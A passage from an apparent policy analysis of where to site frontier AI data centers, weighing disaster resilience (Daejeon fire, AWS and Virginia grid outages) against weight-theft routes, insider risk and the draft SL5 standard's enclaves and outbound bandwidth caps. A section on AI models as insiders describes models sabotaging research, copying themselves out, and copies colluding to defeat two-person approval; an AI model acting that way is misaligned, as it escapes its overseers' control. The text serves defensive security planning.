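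BSI admits that none of its distances follows from a physical law. A committee of the German standards body DKE objected that assessing each site's risks is better than fixing distances in advance. Records of past disasters can mislead. In 2021 the flood in Germany's Ahr valley rose 3.3 meters above the previous high since 1960, according to *Aktualisierte RZ-Standortkriterien vom BSI* (Rüßmann, 2025). BSI's revised rules of December 2024 call for an individual assessment in such valleys but keep the 100 and 200 km limits. A hurricane can be wider than 200 km, so an American developer should probably treat that distance as a minimum.

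BSI leaves attacks with weapons of war outside its scope. The three Yandex data centers that Ukraine hit would have met its distance rule.

Rüßmann notes that keeping data identical at two sites at every moment can become a problem when the sites are more than 100 km apart. An AI developer's backups seldom need to match that closely, because finished weights don't change and a copy of an unfinished model can arrive a few minutes late. The developer can therefore keep its copies on opposite sides of a continent.

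To limit the damage from a grid failure, which grid each site uses matters more than the distance between sites. All the generators on a synchronized grid turn in step, and a disturbance can spread across the entire grid. The mainland United States has three such grids: one in the east, one in the west and one covering most of Texas. Of the five largest AI campuses in Epoch AI's data, four (in Memphis, Indiana, Ohio and Atlanta) are in eastern grid territory, although they are hundreds of kilometers apart. The fifth is in Abilene, Texas. Most of continental Europe shares one grid, so a German operator can't put sites on separate grids without going abroad.

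Heat also covers large areas. More than half of the world's data center capacity is at risk from rising temperatures, heat waves, drought and water stress, according to *The summer heat is hitting data centers hard* (Hale, 2026). Demand on the grid run by PJM, the largest US grid operator, probably reached a record on July 2, 2026. ReliabilityFirst, a regional reliability body, reports that PJM told large customers around Baltimore and Washington and in Virginia that it might ask them to switch to backup generators at 15 minutes' notice. In the end it didn't need to.

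### What a week's outage costs

Developers regularly save the state of a training run, and each saved state is called a checkpoint. If a failure comes at a random moment, it destroys half an interval's work on average. Saving more often reduces that loss but interrupts training more often. If each save pauses training for a time C, the interval between saves is T, and failures come every M hours on average, the share of time lost is about

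C/T + T/(2M)

A developer loses the least time when the interval between checkpoints is T = √(2CM), where C is the pause to save each checkpoint and M is the average time between failures. With a ten-second pause and a failure every five hours, the best interval is ten minutes, and the developer loses about 3.3% of its time. Clusters with many thousands of chips have small breakdowns often enough that developers need frequent checkpoints anyway.

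A fire or flood destroys little work if another site has a recent checkpoint. A checkpoint is larger than the weights because it also includes other numbers that the training software needs to continue. Sending a ten-terabyte checkpoint to another site takes over two hours at ten gigabits per second, or about 13 minutes at a hundred. A link that fast would also let a thief who got inside send out stolen data more quickly. After a disaster, the run might lose a few hours' work out of several months. Most of the cost comes from the chips standing idle until the site reopens.

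Inference has no equivalent of a checkpoint. When the chips stop, users lose the service immediately, and most won't wait a week for a response.

For example, suppose a developer has a gigawatt of computing worth $40 billion, uses half for inference and half for training, and loses one site for a week. At the earlier estimate of $22 million for each idle day, the losses would be:

| | One campus | One of five equal sites |
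|---|---|---|
| Capacity left | None | 80% |
| Value of the idle time | $154 million | $31 million |
| Inference | All requests fail | Continues, once other sites take over |
| Training | 7 days lost | Equivalent of 2.8 days lost |

In the second case, the developer keeps the same number of chips on inference, which leaves training with three fifths of its usual number. In both cases, the developer also loses any training work the failed site had done since its last checkpoint. If one training run spans all five sites, it stops until engineers restart it on the other four.

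The five-site developer will have week-long outages more often. If each site has a 5% chance of one in a given year, the chance that at least one site has one is 23%. But the developer can choose which work to delay, and it would have to cut inference only if three of the five sites were down at once.

### The Daejeon fire

South Korea's government ran 647 computer systems at a data center in Daejeon. On September 26, 2025, workers were replacing lithium-ion batteries in a fifth-floor server room when sparks from one of them started a fire. Firefighters needed nearly 22 hours to put it out completely, according to The Korea Times (2025). The fire destroyed 96 systems, and staff shut down the other 551, about 85% of the total, to protect them from the heat, according to BEST Magazine's *South Korea data centre fire halts 647 government services*.

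One of the destroyed systems, G-Drive, stored officials' work files in the building that burned and had no backup. Asia Business Daily's *"We Will Accelerate Recovery"... 858TB of Government Officials' Work Data Lost* reports that the 858 terabytes of files were virtually unrecoverable.

The other 95 destroyed systems had data backups but no standby server ready to take over. Only 28 systems in the whole data center had one, according to figures from a lawmaker's office in Asia Business Daily's *NIRS Daejeon Headquarters*. The government planned to rebuild the destroyed systems at its data center in Daegu and estimated that this would take up to two weeks, according to Asia Business Daily's *Fifth-Floor Data Center at NIRS Destroyed by Fire, All Core Systems Halted*. That estimate was too optimistic, as 450 of 709 affected services were running again almost four weeks after the fire, according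 to w.media's *South Korea DC fire* (2025), which uses a higher total than the first reports.

An AI developer that backs up its weights in another city could still be unable to run them if it has no machines there, as happened to the other 95 systems.

### The AWS outage of October 2025

Dispersing data centers does not protect them from a software fault in a system they share. At 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on October 19, 2025, an outage began in AWS's Virginia region that lasted fourteen and a half hours. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces it to a fault in the software that maintains the internet addresses of DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services depend on.

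For safety, AWS ran three copies of the program that updates these addresses, each in a different availability zone. One copy fell far behind and wrote an old list of addresses over a newer one. Another copy then deleted the old list as out of date, which left DynamoDB with no address. The software couldn't repair the error, so engineers had to fix it by hand. Using three zones didn't prevent the failure, and running several copies was part of the cause, because all three updated the same record.

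Engineers restored the addresses in a little over two and a half hours. By then another system had lost contact with many of the region's servers, and it became overloaded when it tried to reconnect to them all. AWS had no established procedure for this, and customers had trouble starting new servers until the following afternoon. Servers already running stayed up, so a training run might have continued if it didn't need DynamoDB or a replacement machine. An inference service that adds servers as demand rises could have run short of capacity.

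Some of the effects reached other regions:

- For about an hour and a half, customers in every AWS region who used one common type of login couldn't run queries on Redshift, a data analysis service, because Redshift looked up their user groups in Virginia.
- Some customers elsewhere couldn't sign in to the console they use to manage their servers.
- AWS's support center switched to another region as planned, but then turned away legitimate users because an account system was sending it invalid data.

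The outage also disrupted Amazon's own shopping site, according to Nation Thailand's *AWS restores services after overnight DNS failure in US-EAST-1 region* (2025). Customers who kept copies of their DynamoDB tables in other regions could still use those copies, though they were out of sync with the Virginia tables until the repair. AWS then switched off the faulty address software worldwide while it worked on a fix, which suggests that other regions had the same flaw.

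In November 2026, a network upgrade and a hidden software bug caused a global Microsoft outage that lasted more than 24 hours and affected OpenAI, Anthropic and many others, according to *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026).

### The Virginia power event of July 2026

Northern Virginia has the world's largest collection of data centers. At 7:56 a.m. on July 22, 2026, a conductor pulled loose from a high-voltage line there, apparently because badly tightened bolts had made a joint overheat. *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) gives the preliminary findings of PJM and the local utility, Dominion. The grid's protective equipment isolated the fault within a twentieth of a second. It then tried several times to reconnect the line, as designed, and isolated the fault again each time.

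Data centers in two separate clusters responded to the disturbance by switching to their own backup power, which took about 3,000 MW of demand off the grid in the first wave. This loss of demand raised the voltage, and about 1,000 MW more then left the grid. PJM puts the total at about 3,800 MW, roughly three times the electrical power for computing at the largest AI campus. Operators brought supply and demand back within limits in nine minutes, and the data centers returned to the grid within half an hour. The disturbance reached from Washington to Chicago (McLaughlin, 2026, *Massive disconnect of power roiled largest US electric grid*).

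Neither PJM nor Dominion reported that any computing stopped, so onsite power seems to have kept the data centers running. But their switch to onsite power put the grid they share at risk. PJM says such spikes can damage equipment or set off further disturbances, and that similar events in 2024 and 2025 involved only about 1,500 MW each. Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's operating committee, said the data centers were "too sensitive to the kind of voltage that they like."

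Spreading the same capacity over more buildings in Virginia wouldn't have helped, because many separate buildings reacted the same way. A single very large campus could cause the same problem. If a ten-gigawatt campus of the kind OpenAI has leased switched to backup power at once, the grid would lose more than twice as much demand as it did in July.

Rules requiring data centers to stay connected through grid disturbances up to a set size could reduce the danger for both concentrated and dispersed layouts. PJM and NERC, the body that writes North American grid standards, submitted separate proposals to the federal regulator in November, according to *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026). Wharton expected NERC's minimum requirements for tolerating disturbances to follow only in 2027.

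### What distance needs in order to work

A second site protects a developer against an accident at the first only if the two sites use different grids or at least one can run without grid power. Each site also has to keep working when login, address or control systems elsewhere fail. Installing updates at one site at a time helps keep a faulty update from stopping every site. The second site needs a current copy of the model weights.

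Finally, the surviving sites need enough spare capacity to take on the failed site's work. In October 2026 an underground cable fault cut the power to one of three zones in Google's London region and disrupted services for about six hours. Overloaded fallback zones prolonged the effects, according to *Google Cloud* (2026), an article in a German data storage magazine.

Spare capacity costs less with more sites. To keep full capacity after losing any one of n equal sites, a developer must buy extra chips equal to 1/(n − 1) of the number it needs. For a gigawatt of computing at $40 billion, the spare capacity would cost $40 billion with two sites, $10 billion with five and $4.4 billion with ten.

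Spending even $10 billion on idle spare chips works out to $2 billion a year over a five-year life. At the 5% risk assumed above, a developer with five sites would have a week's outage about once every four years, so each outage would have to do $8 billion of harm to justify the expense. Losing the use of the failed site's chips for a week would account for about $31 million of that. Idle spares therefore make sense only for a developer that would lose enormous sums from a short interruption. Most would do better to keep every chip busy and switch training chips to inference in an emergency. The switch is fast enough only if the sites taking over already hold the weights, which gives thieves more readable copies to target.

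A single campus can deal with grid failures by generating its own power. BSI accepts this as a partial substitute for separation. In a group of three or more sites, two may share a grid segment if both have backup systems that can run them at full load for 120 hours. Running a gigawatt campus for that long would take about 30 million liters of diesel. Gas turbines need less stored fuel but depend on a pipeline. Since training can pause without losing much work, the developer could save money by buying backup generation only for inference.

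Onsite power can also fail. In London the backup generators didn't start because of an error in their control logic, and the Daejeon fire began in the servers' backup batteries. Recorded data center fires and power failures have doubled since 2024, according to DCD's *Number of data center fires and power failures has doubled since 2024*, though the number of data centers has grown too. A developer that relies on one campus needs to test its generators under full load and keep its batteries well away from its chips. It would still need another site to keep its service running if a flood covered the whole campus.

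## How each added site widens the routes to theft and the number of insiders

The earlier theft formula treats each site with readable weights as a separate chance for a thief. This assumption fits a burglar, who has to go to a particular building, better than a hacker with an administrator's password. The safety a developer gains from having fewer sites therefore depends on how thieves are likely to get in.

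### Sorting the 38 routes

In 2024, RAND grouped 38 routes for stealing model weights by method, such as supply chain attacks or human intelligence. The table below instead groups them by what gives a thief more chances to use each one.

| What adds chances | Routes | What they include |
|---|---|---|
| More sites | 10 | Walking in, planting devices, defeating electronic locks and cameras, opening protected hardware, armed break-ins, military takeover, tampered equipment and building services, leaked signals, tapped lines, infecting offline networks |
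| More readable copies | 3 | Poorly guarded extra copies, configuration mistakes, neglected alternative logins |
| More people with access | 3 | Bribery, extortion, placing an agent in a job |
| None of these, for the most part | 22 | Stolen credentials, flaws in shared software, weak encryption or login systems, attacks on AI software, copying a model through its answers, laptops in homes and hotels, compromised code libraries and vendors, pressure on the company itself |

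Several routes could go in more than one row. A flaw in shared software exposes every site, but each extra site is another place where somebody may forget to install the update. Phishing also gets easier as the number of employees grows.

The number of routes in a row is a poor measure of risk because a thief needs only one that works. Even if a developer closed four of its five sites, most of the 22 routes in the last row would stay as open as before. RAND warns that spending more to defend against one kind of attack doesn't make up for a gap elsewhere.

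Nobody knows how much of the risk of theft comes from routes that depend on the number of sites. Almost 12% of more than 20,000 data breaches that US government bodies have made public involved some physical element, but few of those thieves were state-backed spies. The experts RAND interviewed mostly agreed about ordinary hacking but disagreed widely about physical entry, supply chains and human intelligence, where the number of sites matters most.

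### Doors, suppliers and cables

A thief who gets near the machines needs little equipment. RAND found a USB cable selling for $180 with a hidden chip that gives an attacker remote control of a device. At Sumitomo Mitsui Bank in London, thieves posing as overnight janitors installed keyloggers, which record everything a person types. Robbers in Chicago broke into one data center four times in two years and incapacitated the guard the last time.

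RAND's defenses against such people have to operate at every site. At SL3, every path from a public space to the machines must pass at least two locked doors or staffed checkpoints. Guards sweep the premises for intruders about once an hour and search for unauthorized devices about once a month. Hourly sweeps add up to 8,760 a year at one site and 43,800 at five, and a single careless sweep may be enough for a thief to succeed.

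Attackers can also get in through building services contractors. Hackers entered the American retailer Target through its heating and air conditioning contractor and took the financial details of 110 million customers. A developer with campuses in five regions will probably hire different cooling firms, electricians and cleaners in each, which gives an attacker more companies to choose from. Yahoo News reported that the planners of the Stuxnet attack on Iran's uranium plant at Natanz set up several front companies and attacked five suppliers to get one mechanic inside with a USB drive.

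If a developer buys all its servers from one compromised factory, tampered chips in those servers are just as dangerous on one campus as on five. Extra sites add to this risk mainly through local purchases, more deliveries and more repairs, each of which gives someone a chance to swap a part.

Each new site also needs network links. If every site has a direct line to every other, five sites need 10 lines and ten sites need 45. If one site serves as a hub for the rest, they need only four and nine. Someone who taps an encrypted line gets nothing useful without the keys, but thieves can sometimes recover keys from the faint electrical signals that computers give off. Researchers have done this from outside the room, using equipment that cost $3,000. A key is small enough to steal this way, though many experts think the signals carry too little data for anyone to steal a whole model.

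### RAND's limits on copies and people

RAND has strict advice about who controls copies of a model's weights but sets no specific limit on how many a developer may have. At SL3, a developer keeps its weights in "a small number of centrally managed locations", which may include separate copies for training, research and serving customers. At SL4, RAND explicitly allows several protected installations, each with its own copy, and an installation can be anything from one device to a whole data center.

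Several people must approve each new copy, including a senior executive such as the head of information security. RAND's example of a reason to add one is opening a new data center. Employees can't make copies for themselves.

Unofficial copies of model weights can multiply even on a single campus. Training leaves old checkpoints behind, and a researcher may make a temporary copy and forget it. RAND cites a US Department of Veterans Affairs employee whose stolen laptop held the personal data of 17.5 million people. A developer with one site and no record of its copies could easily be more exposed to theft than one with five sites and five known copies.

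RAND is more exact about people. At SL3 it sets three limits:

- 100 people may run their own code on the weights through a system that restricts how much data comes out.
- 50 people may work with the weights directly on an isolated network.
- 20 people may make copies.

These limits apply to the whole developer, so opening a site doesn't raise them. They also don't cover guards and technicians, who aren't permitted to read the weights but have physical access to the machines.

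RAND suggests that each researcher in the largest group could take out one gigabyte of results a month, and that perhaps 50 accounts would have this allowance. At that rate, a thief with one account would need 83 years to remove a one-terabyte model, while a thief who controlled all 50 would need 20 months. RAND advises assuming that the useful part of a model is at least ten times smaller than the file, which cuts the time to about eight years with one account or two months with all 50.

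RAND also suggests capping everyone's combined output at 1% of the weights a year. This is hard to reconcile with its suggested allowance for each researcher, because 50 researchers using their full allowance would exceed the combined cap for a one-terabyte model within a week. The combined cap is safer because it applies no matter how many accounts a thief controls.

### A break-in through a login provider

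Some thieves get in through software or services that another company runs. According to RAND, the hacking group Lapsus$ gained access to 366 companies in 2022 through Okta, which manages logins for other businesses. The group had entered Okta through a supplier with access to Okta's systems.

An AI developer that relied on such a login service would be equally exposed to this kind of attack with one data center campus or five. It could limit the damage by keeping its business systems separate from the systems that hold model weights, however many sites it had.

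A thief who reached only the business systems might still find something useful. RAND says that intelligence services often begin by looking for employees who are influential or vulnerable in some way, and salary records and private messages would help them find such people.

### Know-how that can't be kept in one place

Like model weights, the techniques that make training more efficient are worth stealing. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended RAND's earlier work to these techniques. Between 2012 and 2023, better techniques halved the computing needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. A rival that learned the best methods could save years of work, though it would still need chips and data to train a model.

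These methods exist in code, documents, chat messages and researchers' memories, and someone can reveal one in conversation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count 44 ways to obtain them. The experts they consulted rated human intelligence gathering and careless talk as highly feasible routes even for the least capable attackers.

Gathering the chips on one campus does almost nothing to protect this kind of secret. The main defense is compartmentalization, dividing information so that few people know all of it. At the higher security levels, this includes limiting researchers' travel and communication, which would probably slow their work more than guarding a file does.

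### Rivals in the same building

Many data center owners rent racks in one building to several companies, an arrangement known as colocation. It accounts for more than 90% of public data centers and about a fifth of the world's computing capacity, according to *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies* (Shah and Feldman, 2026). An American developer could be training a model one rack away from a Chinese company that has to obey Beijing's intelligence laws, and landlords rarely advertise their other tenants.

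Tenants and short-term contractors routinely enter shared data centers to replace servers, and one of them could plant a listening device or install an altered part. Shah and Feldman also point to flaws in shared software, chips and cooling systems that sometimes let one tenant see into another's systems. They describe a risk but give no example of a tenant stealing a neighbor's model weights.

RAND's rules would exclude much of this space. At SL3, machines that hold weights can't be shared with other organizations, and the developer or a professional security firm, not the building's owner, must handle physical security. At SL4, the developer's hardware must have at least its own room. RAND suspects standard cloud services can't meet the SL4 rules for storing weights, though a specialized service might.

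A developer that leases a whole campus can avoid rival tenants. One that wants thirty small sites quickly is more likely to rent part of a building, where rivals are harder to avoid. Vacancy rates have been near zero for three years, and Shah and Feldman write that tenants take whatever space they can get. Dispersal can therefore weaken the average site as well as increase the number of sites.

American rules currently offer little protection. A January 2025 US rule limited where companies could store model weights and required them to keep the weights on servers separate from other companies' data. That rule is effectively dead, as is a 2024 proposal to make cloud providers check who was training AI on their machines. The Commerce Department also drafted restrictions on Chinese equipment in American data centers, but the Trump administration shelved them in early 2026.

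### The power of the host state

Most of RAND's analysis assumes that a foreign state is trying to steal weights secretly and from a distance. But a state can send soldiers to a data center on its own soil. On the day of the 2021 coup in Myanmar, the army broke into data centers across the country and held resisting employees at gunpoint. RAND says developers will find it much harder to protect weights in countries whose intelligence services have a history of using the state's power at home.

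A government can also use quieter methods, such as searching an engineer's laptop at the airport, requiring a local supplier to cooperate, or threatening employees with prison or threatening their families. These threats are especially damaging because they work on many people at once. A rule that two employees must be present protects against one corrupt employee, but a government that can arrest one employee can usually arrest both.

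The risk of theft by a host government depends more on the number of countries than on the number of sites. Ten data centers in one country are within reach of one host government, while three data centers in three countries are within reach of three. A developer that disperses only within its home country adds no new host government. A developer that builds abroad can reduce the risk by choosing which work to send there and keeping readable weights at home.

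### Counting insiders

Staffing a post with two people around the clock takes 336 person-hours a week. At 40 hours each, that requires just over eight employees, or closer to ten allowing for holidays, illness and training. Suppose each employee has a 0.1% chance per year of being compromised, through bribery, threats or their own choice. The chance that at least one is compromised in a given year is then 1.0% for a crew of 10 and 4.9% for a group of 50.

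Under a two-person rule, a thief needs two compromised people who can work together. A crew of 10 has 45 possible pairs, so five crews at separate sites have 225. If the developer moves all 50 people to one site and lets any two of them work together, there are 1,225.

| Layout | At least one person compromised | At least two compromised at the same site |
|---|---|---|
| One site with 10 people | 1.0% | 0.004% |
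| Five sites with 10 people each | 4.9% | 0.02% |
| One site with 50 people | 4.9% | 0.12% |

Concentration therefore helps when it lets the developer employ fewer people. Gathering the same people in one place leaves the risk from a single insider unchanged and makes a colluding pair about five times as likely.

Concentrating chips on one campus saves more jobs in some roles than in others. Each site needs its own gate crew, but the number of technicians who replace failed servers depends mostly on the number of chips. If a developer needs 200 technicians in any layout and a gate crew of 10 for each site, one campus employs 210 people and five sites employ 250. The chance of at least one compromised employee is only slightly higher across the five sites, at 22.1% compared with 18.9% on the campus.

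On these figures, the single campus would have 21,945 possible pairs, compared with 6,125 for the five sites. The developer can cut the campus total to 4,305 by dividing it into five halls with separate crews of 42, none of whom can enter another hall. Without internal divisions, a large campus loses much of the potential benefit of having fewer employees.

The calculation treats employees as independent, but a thief who has recruited one person may get that person to recruit a friend. The US government's standard security guidance suggests rotating duties so that the same two people don't always work together. Rotation delays accomplices who are willing to wait, but doesn't stop them. If partners change at random, two accomplices in a crew of 10 would be paired on about one shift in nine, and two in a pool of 50 on about one in 49. Even in the larger pool, someone who works 220 shifts a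 year would be paired with an accomplice four or five times a year.

### Vetting under the draft SL5 Standard

The March 2026 draft by Thiergart and colleagues assigns every job at a developer to one of five sensitivity levels, from ordinary corporate access (SenL-1) to custodians of the weights (SenL-5). Employees at every level fill in a long disclosure form modeled on the one the US government uses for security clearances. The other requirements become stricter at higher levels:

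| Level | Added requirements |
|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | Confidentiality agreement, consent to monitoring, periodic criminal checks |
| SenL-3 | Reporting of foreign contacts, limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Interviews with the employee and references, notice of travel, acceptance of two-person approval |
| SenL-5 | Special rules for custodians, intensive monitoring, restrictions after leaving the job |

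The developer screens people again every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest, or sooner if monitoring turns up something worrying.

The draft has two separate two-person rules, and only one of them requires more staff as sites are added. The other requires two people, at least one of them a SenL-5 custodian, to approve sensitive operations on the weights. Software can enforce this rule by splitting a secret key between the two people, so a small group might be able to approve operations for many sites.

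The other rule allows only SenL-5 staff to enter the protected areas unescorted and requires two authorized people to be there at all times. Everyone else, including visiting repair technicians and SenL-4 employees, needs a SenL-5 escort throughout. Each protected area in constant use would therefore need eight to ten people with the highest clearance, or 40 to 50 across five data centers, plus enough others to escort visitors.

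An office where researchers access the protected network, such as one in San Francisco, also counts as a protected area, with the same entry rules. A developer with one campus and four such offices could need as many custodians as a developer with five campuses.

Thiergart and colleagues doubt that a private company can vet people well enough. They call their vetting system the strongest feasible private approximation of government clearances, but leave open whether it is sufficient for SL5. Companies can use only records that private employers may lawfully see, so the draft suggests that they may need classified contracts, shared government information or new legal powers. These doubts seem justified, because the draft assumes attackers with budgets of up to $1 billion. Such an attacker can easily afford to bribe a second employee, so the two-person rule relies mainly on the chance that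 somebody refuses and reports the offer.

Even if an employee reports a recruitment attempt, the report might not deter the attacker. RAND points out that recruiters can hide who they work for and adapt their story to the employee's beliefs. For example, they might tell someone who thinks AI is advancing too quickly that a leak would slow progress.

Location also affects vetting. The draft leaves open how to screen foreign citizens and staff at offices abroad to an equivalent standard, and whether California and Illinois privacy laws allow enough monitoring. Staff at a site in a new jurisdiction may therefore be less thoroughly vetted.

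American developers would lose many of their researchers if they excluded foreigners. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* argues against doing so and recommends technology control plans, which companies in other export-controlled industries have used for decades to manage foreign employees' access. It also mentions the US administration's pledge of assistance, which could ease the shortage of information if it includes help with background checks.

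The Institute for Security and Technology thinks that unless frontier developers change course, they will probably not reach SL5 before AI can automate AI research.

### Known insider cases at AI companies

The best-documented case is that of Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer. The US Justice Department said that Ding copied confidential files on Google's AI chips and supercomputing software to a personal cloud account while secretly working with Chinese technology companies. A federal jury convicted Ding of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026. The case also suggests that badge records are weak evidence of who is on site if employees scan each other's badges. Prosecutors said that a colleague had scanned Ding's badge at a Google building to make it look as though Ding was at work there when Ding was in China.

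The two leaks of leading models mentioned earlier both involved copies outside the developer, so neither leaker had to enter one of the developer's data centers. Meta had given its 2023 model to approved researchers, and somebody posted it online within about a week. Mistral's chief executive blamed its leak on an employee of a customer with early access.

None of these three cases is known to involve data center staff, so they support limiting copies and researchers' access more than they support having fewer sites. They are also only the cases that became public. National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of top-level state operations they knew of had never become public, and a technician who copied weights for an intelligence service would have good reason to keep quiet.

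Colleagues who pay closer attention might catch some insiders early. In a US Defense Department study of employees convicted of taking data, other people had noticed worrying behavior before the arrest in almost 40% of cases. Developers need a way for staff at remote sites to report such concerns, and someone to act on them.

### AI models as insiders

AI models may also be insiders. The US government defines insider risk as harm from someone with authorized access, "wittingly or unwittingly". *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) applies this definition to AI models, which increasingly have such access at the companies that build them. The draft SL5 Standard also treats a model that tries to sabotage research or copy itself out as a distinct form of insider threat. It says defenses against states would help considerably against this threat, but leaves measures aimed specifically at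 models to later versions.

The number of insiders is a poor guide to insider risk when some of them are copies of an AI model. Copies of one model share the same weights and may well share the same faults, whereas employees differ in their histories and motives. Running the copies at more sites gives a faulty model more networks through which it could try to escape. A two-person rule could also fail if copies of the same model filled both roles, since whatever led one to approve a theft could lead the other to approve it too.

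## Whether the highest level of weight protection requires few sites

The draft SL5 Standard strictly limits how sites connect but doesn't limit how many there are. Under these rules, a developer could run a finished model at several SL5 sites but would have great difficulty training one model across them. Construction costs and lead times would probably keep the number of such sites small for years anyway.

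### The network in the draft

In their draft, Thiergart and colleagues assume an attack by one of the world's most capable state hacking or intelligence organizations. They mainly have in mind a developer that is close to automating its own AI research. The attack would be comparable to 1,000 people with skills years ahead of anything public, working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. The attackers would also have infrastructure and access that a state has built up over decades. The developer would increasingly profit from using its best model internally rather than selling access to it, so it could afford to cut that model off from the internet.

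Under the draft, the developer does this work on an SL5 Network that has no connection to any outside network. The SL5 Network can extend to other data centers and to researchers' offices, as long as each facility follows all the SL5 rules. Traffic between facilities must pass through at least two encryption devices in a row, made by different suppliers so that a flaw in one product doesn't expose it.

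The SL5 Network contains the Weight Enclaves, which hold every system that reads a protected model's weights, whether for training, inference or studying how the model works internally. Only software that has passed testing and is cryptographically signed may run in an enclave, so nobody can write and try out code there. Researchers and AI models run their experiments elsewhere on the network.

Four rules determine where the enclaves can be and how data moves between them:

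- Each enclave sits in a single facility.
- A developer may have several enclaves at different facilities.
- No network may connect one enclave directly to another.
- Any transfer too large for an enclave's outbound bandwidth limit must travel on encrypted physical media, such as disks, under physical protection.

A small file could presumably still pass from one enclave to another through the wider SL5 Network, since the draft bans only direct connections.

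The draft doesn't explain why it allows encrypted links to offices but not between enclaves. A likely reason is that a fast link between enclaves could carry the weights themselves, so an eavesdropper who broke the encryption could steal them. A link to an office carries research data and the model's answers, and the bandwidth limit restricts how much of the weights could leak through it.

The draft also gives developers some freedom over layout. Each developer decides which of its models are dangerous or valuable enough to need this protection, and the rest can run outside the enclaves. The draft leaves open whether an enclave needs its own building or could be a single room or even a rack, so one campus might hold several enclaves.

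### How long the weights take to leave

The outbound bandwidth limit is a hardware cap on how fast data can leave an enclave over the network. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data center, a thief can't have stolen more than 10 gigabytes, whatever the method. The cap therefore works equally well against a hacker, a corrupt engineer and an AI model copying itself out. It doesn't stop someone from carrying a disk out, so the enclave still needs guards.

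Thiergart and colleagues don't set a figure, because the right limit depends on the size of the model and the threat. For example, a model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) takes up 2 terabytes at two bytes per parameter. The last column of this table assumes four bytes of text per token.

| Outbound limit | Time for 2 terabytes to leave | Tokens of text that can leave each second |
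|---|---|---|
| 1.25 GB per second (a ten-gigabit link) | 27 minutes | About 310 million |
| 1 MB per second | 23 days | 250,000 |
| 100 KB per second | 231 days | 25,000 |
| 10 KB per second | 6.3 years | 2,500 |

A thief who first compresses the weights needs less time than this, according to *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026). Defenders can also use compression, because ordinary text compresses very well and weights are generally harder to compress, according to *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*. A developer that compresses the model's answers before they leave can therefore set a lower limit on outgoing data without losing any answers.

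Against attackers prepared to work for years, a limit of 1 MB per second protects the weights only if somebody notices the theft within about three weeks. At 10 KB per second, the model would probably be long out of date before the thief had all of it. A thief who wants to go unnoticed also has to leave room for normal traffic, and using only a tenth of the 1 MB per second limit would stretch the theft from 23 days to 231.

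A lower limit lets less of the model's work out. If each copy of the model writes 50 tokens a second, a limit of 1 MB per second is enough for the full output of 5,000 copies, and a limit of 100 KB per second is enough for 500. To work within a low limit, the draft suggests that the developer could keep the model's intermediate reasoning inside the enclave and send out only its conclusions, or send out a plan for an experiment and have a less capable model on the wider network carry it out. If nine tenths of the text stays inside, the 100 KB limit is enough for 5,000 copies.

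This approach depends on the weights being much larger than the outputs the developer needs. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge this and say that a developer for whom it isn't true would need other controls. A model that produces large amounts of video, for example, might not meet this condition. For text, the approach is already in commercial use. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) reports that Anthropic limits outbound data.

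Opening more enclaves weakens the protection unless the developer lowers each one's limit. If five enclaves hold the same model and each can send out 1 MB per second, a thief with access to all five could take a different fifth of the file from each and finish in less than five days. Lowering each limit to 200 KB per second brings the time back to 23 days, and the five enclaves together can then send out as much useful work as one could before. The draft describes the limit for a single enclave but not the total across all enclaves, which a later version should probably cover.

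### Running a model at several enclaves, and training one

An enclave that only runs finished models needs to receive each model's weights once. The developer can encrypt the weights, put them on a disk and drive them there. If it releases four new versions a year and has four enclaves besides the one where it trains, it would make 16 deliveries a year.

Training one model across several enclaves is much harder, because the sites have to keep combining their updates to the model. In ordinary training, the chips do this after every step. Even if the sites synchronized only once a day, each would have to send out an update for every parameter. For the trillion-parameter model, at two bytes per parameter, that is 2 terabytes a day, or about 23 MB per second. This is 23 times the limit of 1 MB per second and 231 times the limit of 100 KB per second.

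Raising the limit wouldn't solve the problem. With this kind of training, the daily update is as large as the model itself, so any limit high enough for daily synchronization would also allow the whole model to be copied out in a day. The conflict would ease only if the sites could train together while exchanging far less data, which some newer methods attempt.

The developer could put the updates on disks instead. Thiergart and colleagues give the speculative example of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from feedback on its own attempts, with sites exchanging updates daily on physical media. If four outlying enclaves each exchanged disks with a central one every day, couriers would make 2,920 deliveries a year, compared with 16 for the finished models. A 2-terabyte disk that arrives within a day moves data as fast as the forbidden 23 MB-per-second link. The disks would therefore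 lose the protection of a slow connection and rely on encryption and guards. Thiergart and colleagues accept that training across distant sites may be infeasible under their rules.

The same limit affects backups. A ten-terabyte checkpoint would take 116 days to leave at 1 MB per second, so checkpoints would also have to travel by disk. If a disk leaves once a day and takes a day to arrive, losing the campus would set training back by a day and a half on average. That is tolerable in a run that lasts months, provided the developer has another enclave with enough chips to continue.

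### Why there would be few SL5 sites in practice

The draft bases its building rules on those for the secure rooms where American intelligence agencies handle their most sensitive information. The walls, floor and ceiling must enclose a protected area without gaps. Windows are forbidden unless a safety code requires them, and openings for power, air or fire suppression must keep the barrier intact. Each entrance has two sets of interlocking doors, and wireless devices and video conferencing equipment are banned. A large AI data center needs far more power and cooling than a secure office, so sealing its openings would be a big engineering job. Thiergart and colleagues say that AI data centers may need their own version of the rules.

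Guards have to respond to an alarm within 15 minutes if the sensitive material is locked in approved containers, and within 5 minutes if it isn't. Operators can't lock a running server in a safe, so the 5-minute rule would presumably apply. Each site would then need its own guards close by at all hours.

The draft also requires shielding against the faint signals that computers give off, both for the building and for each rack that processes a protected model. The rack enclosures must weaken signals by 100 decibels, or a factor of ten billion in power, over frequencies from 1 kilohertz to 10 gigahertz.

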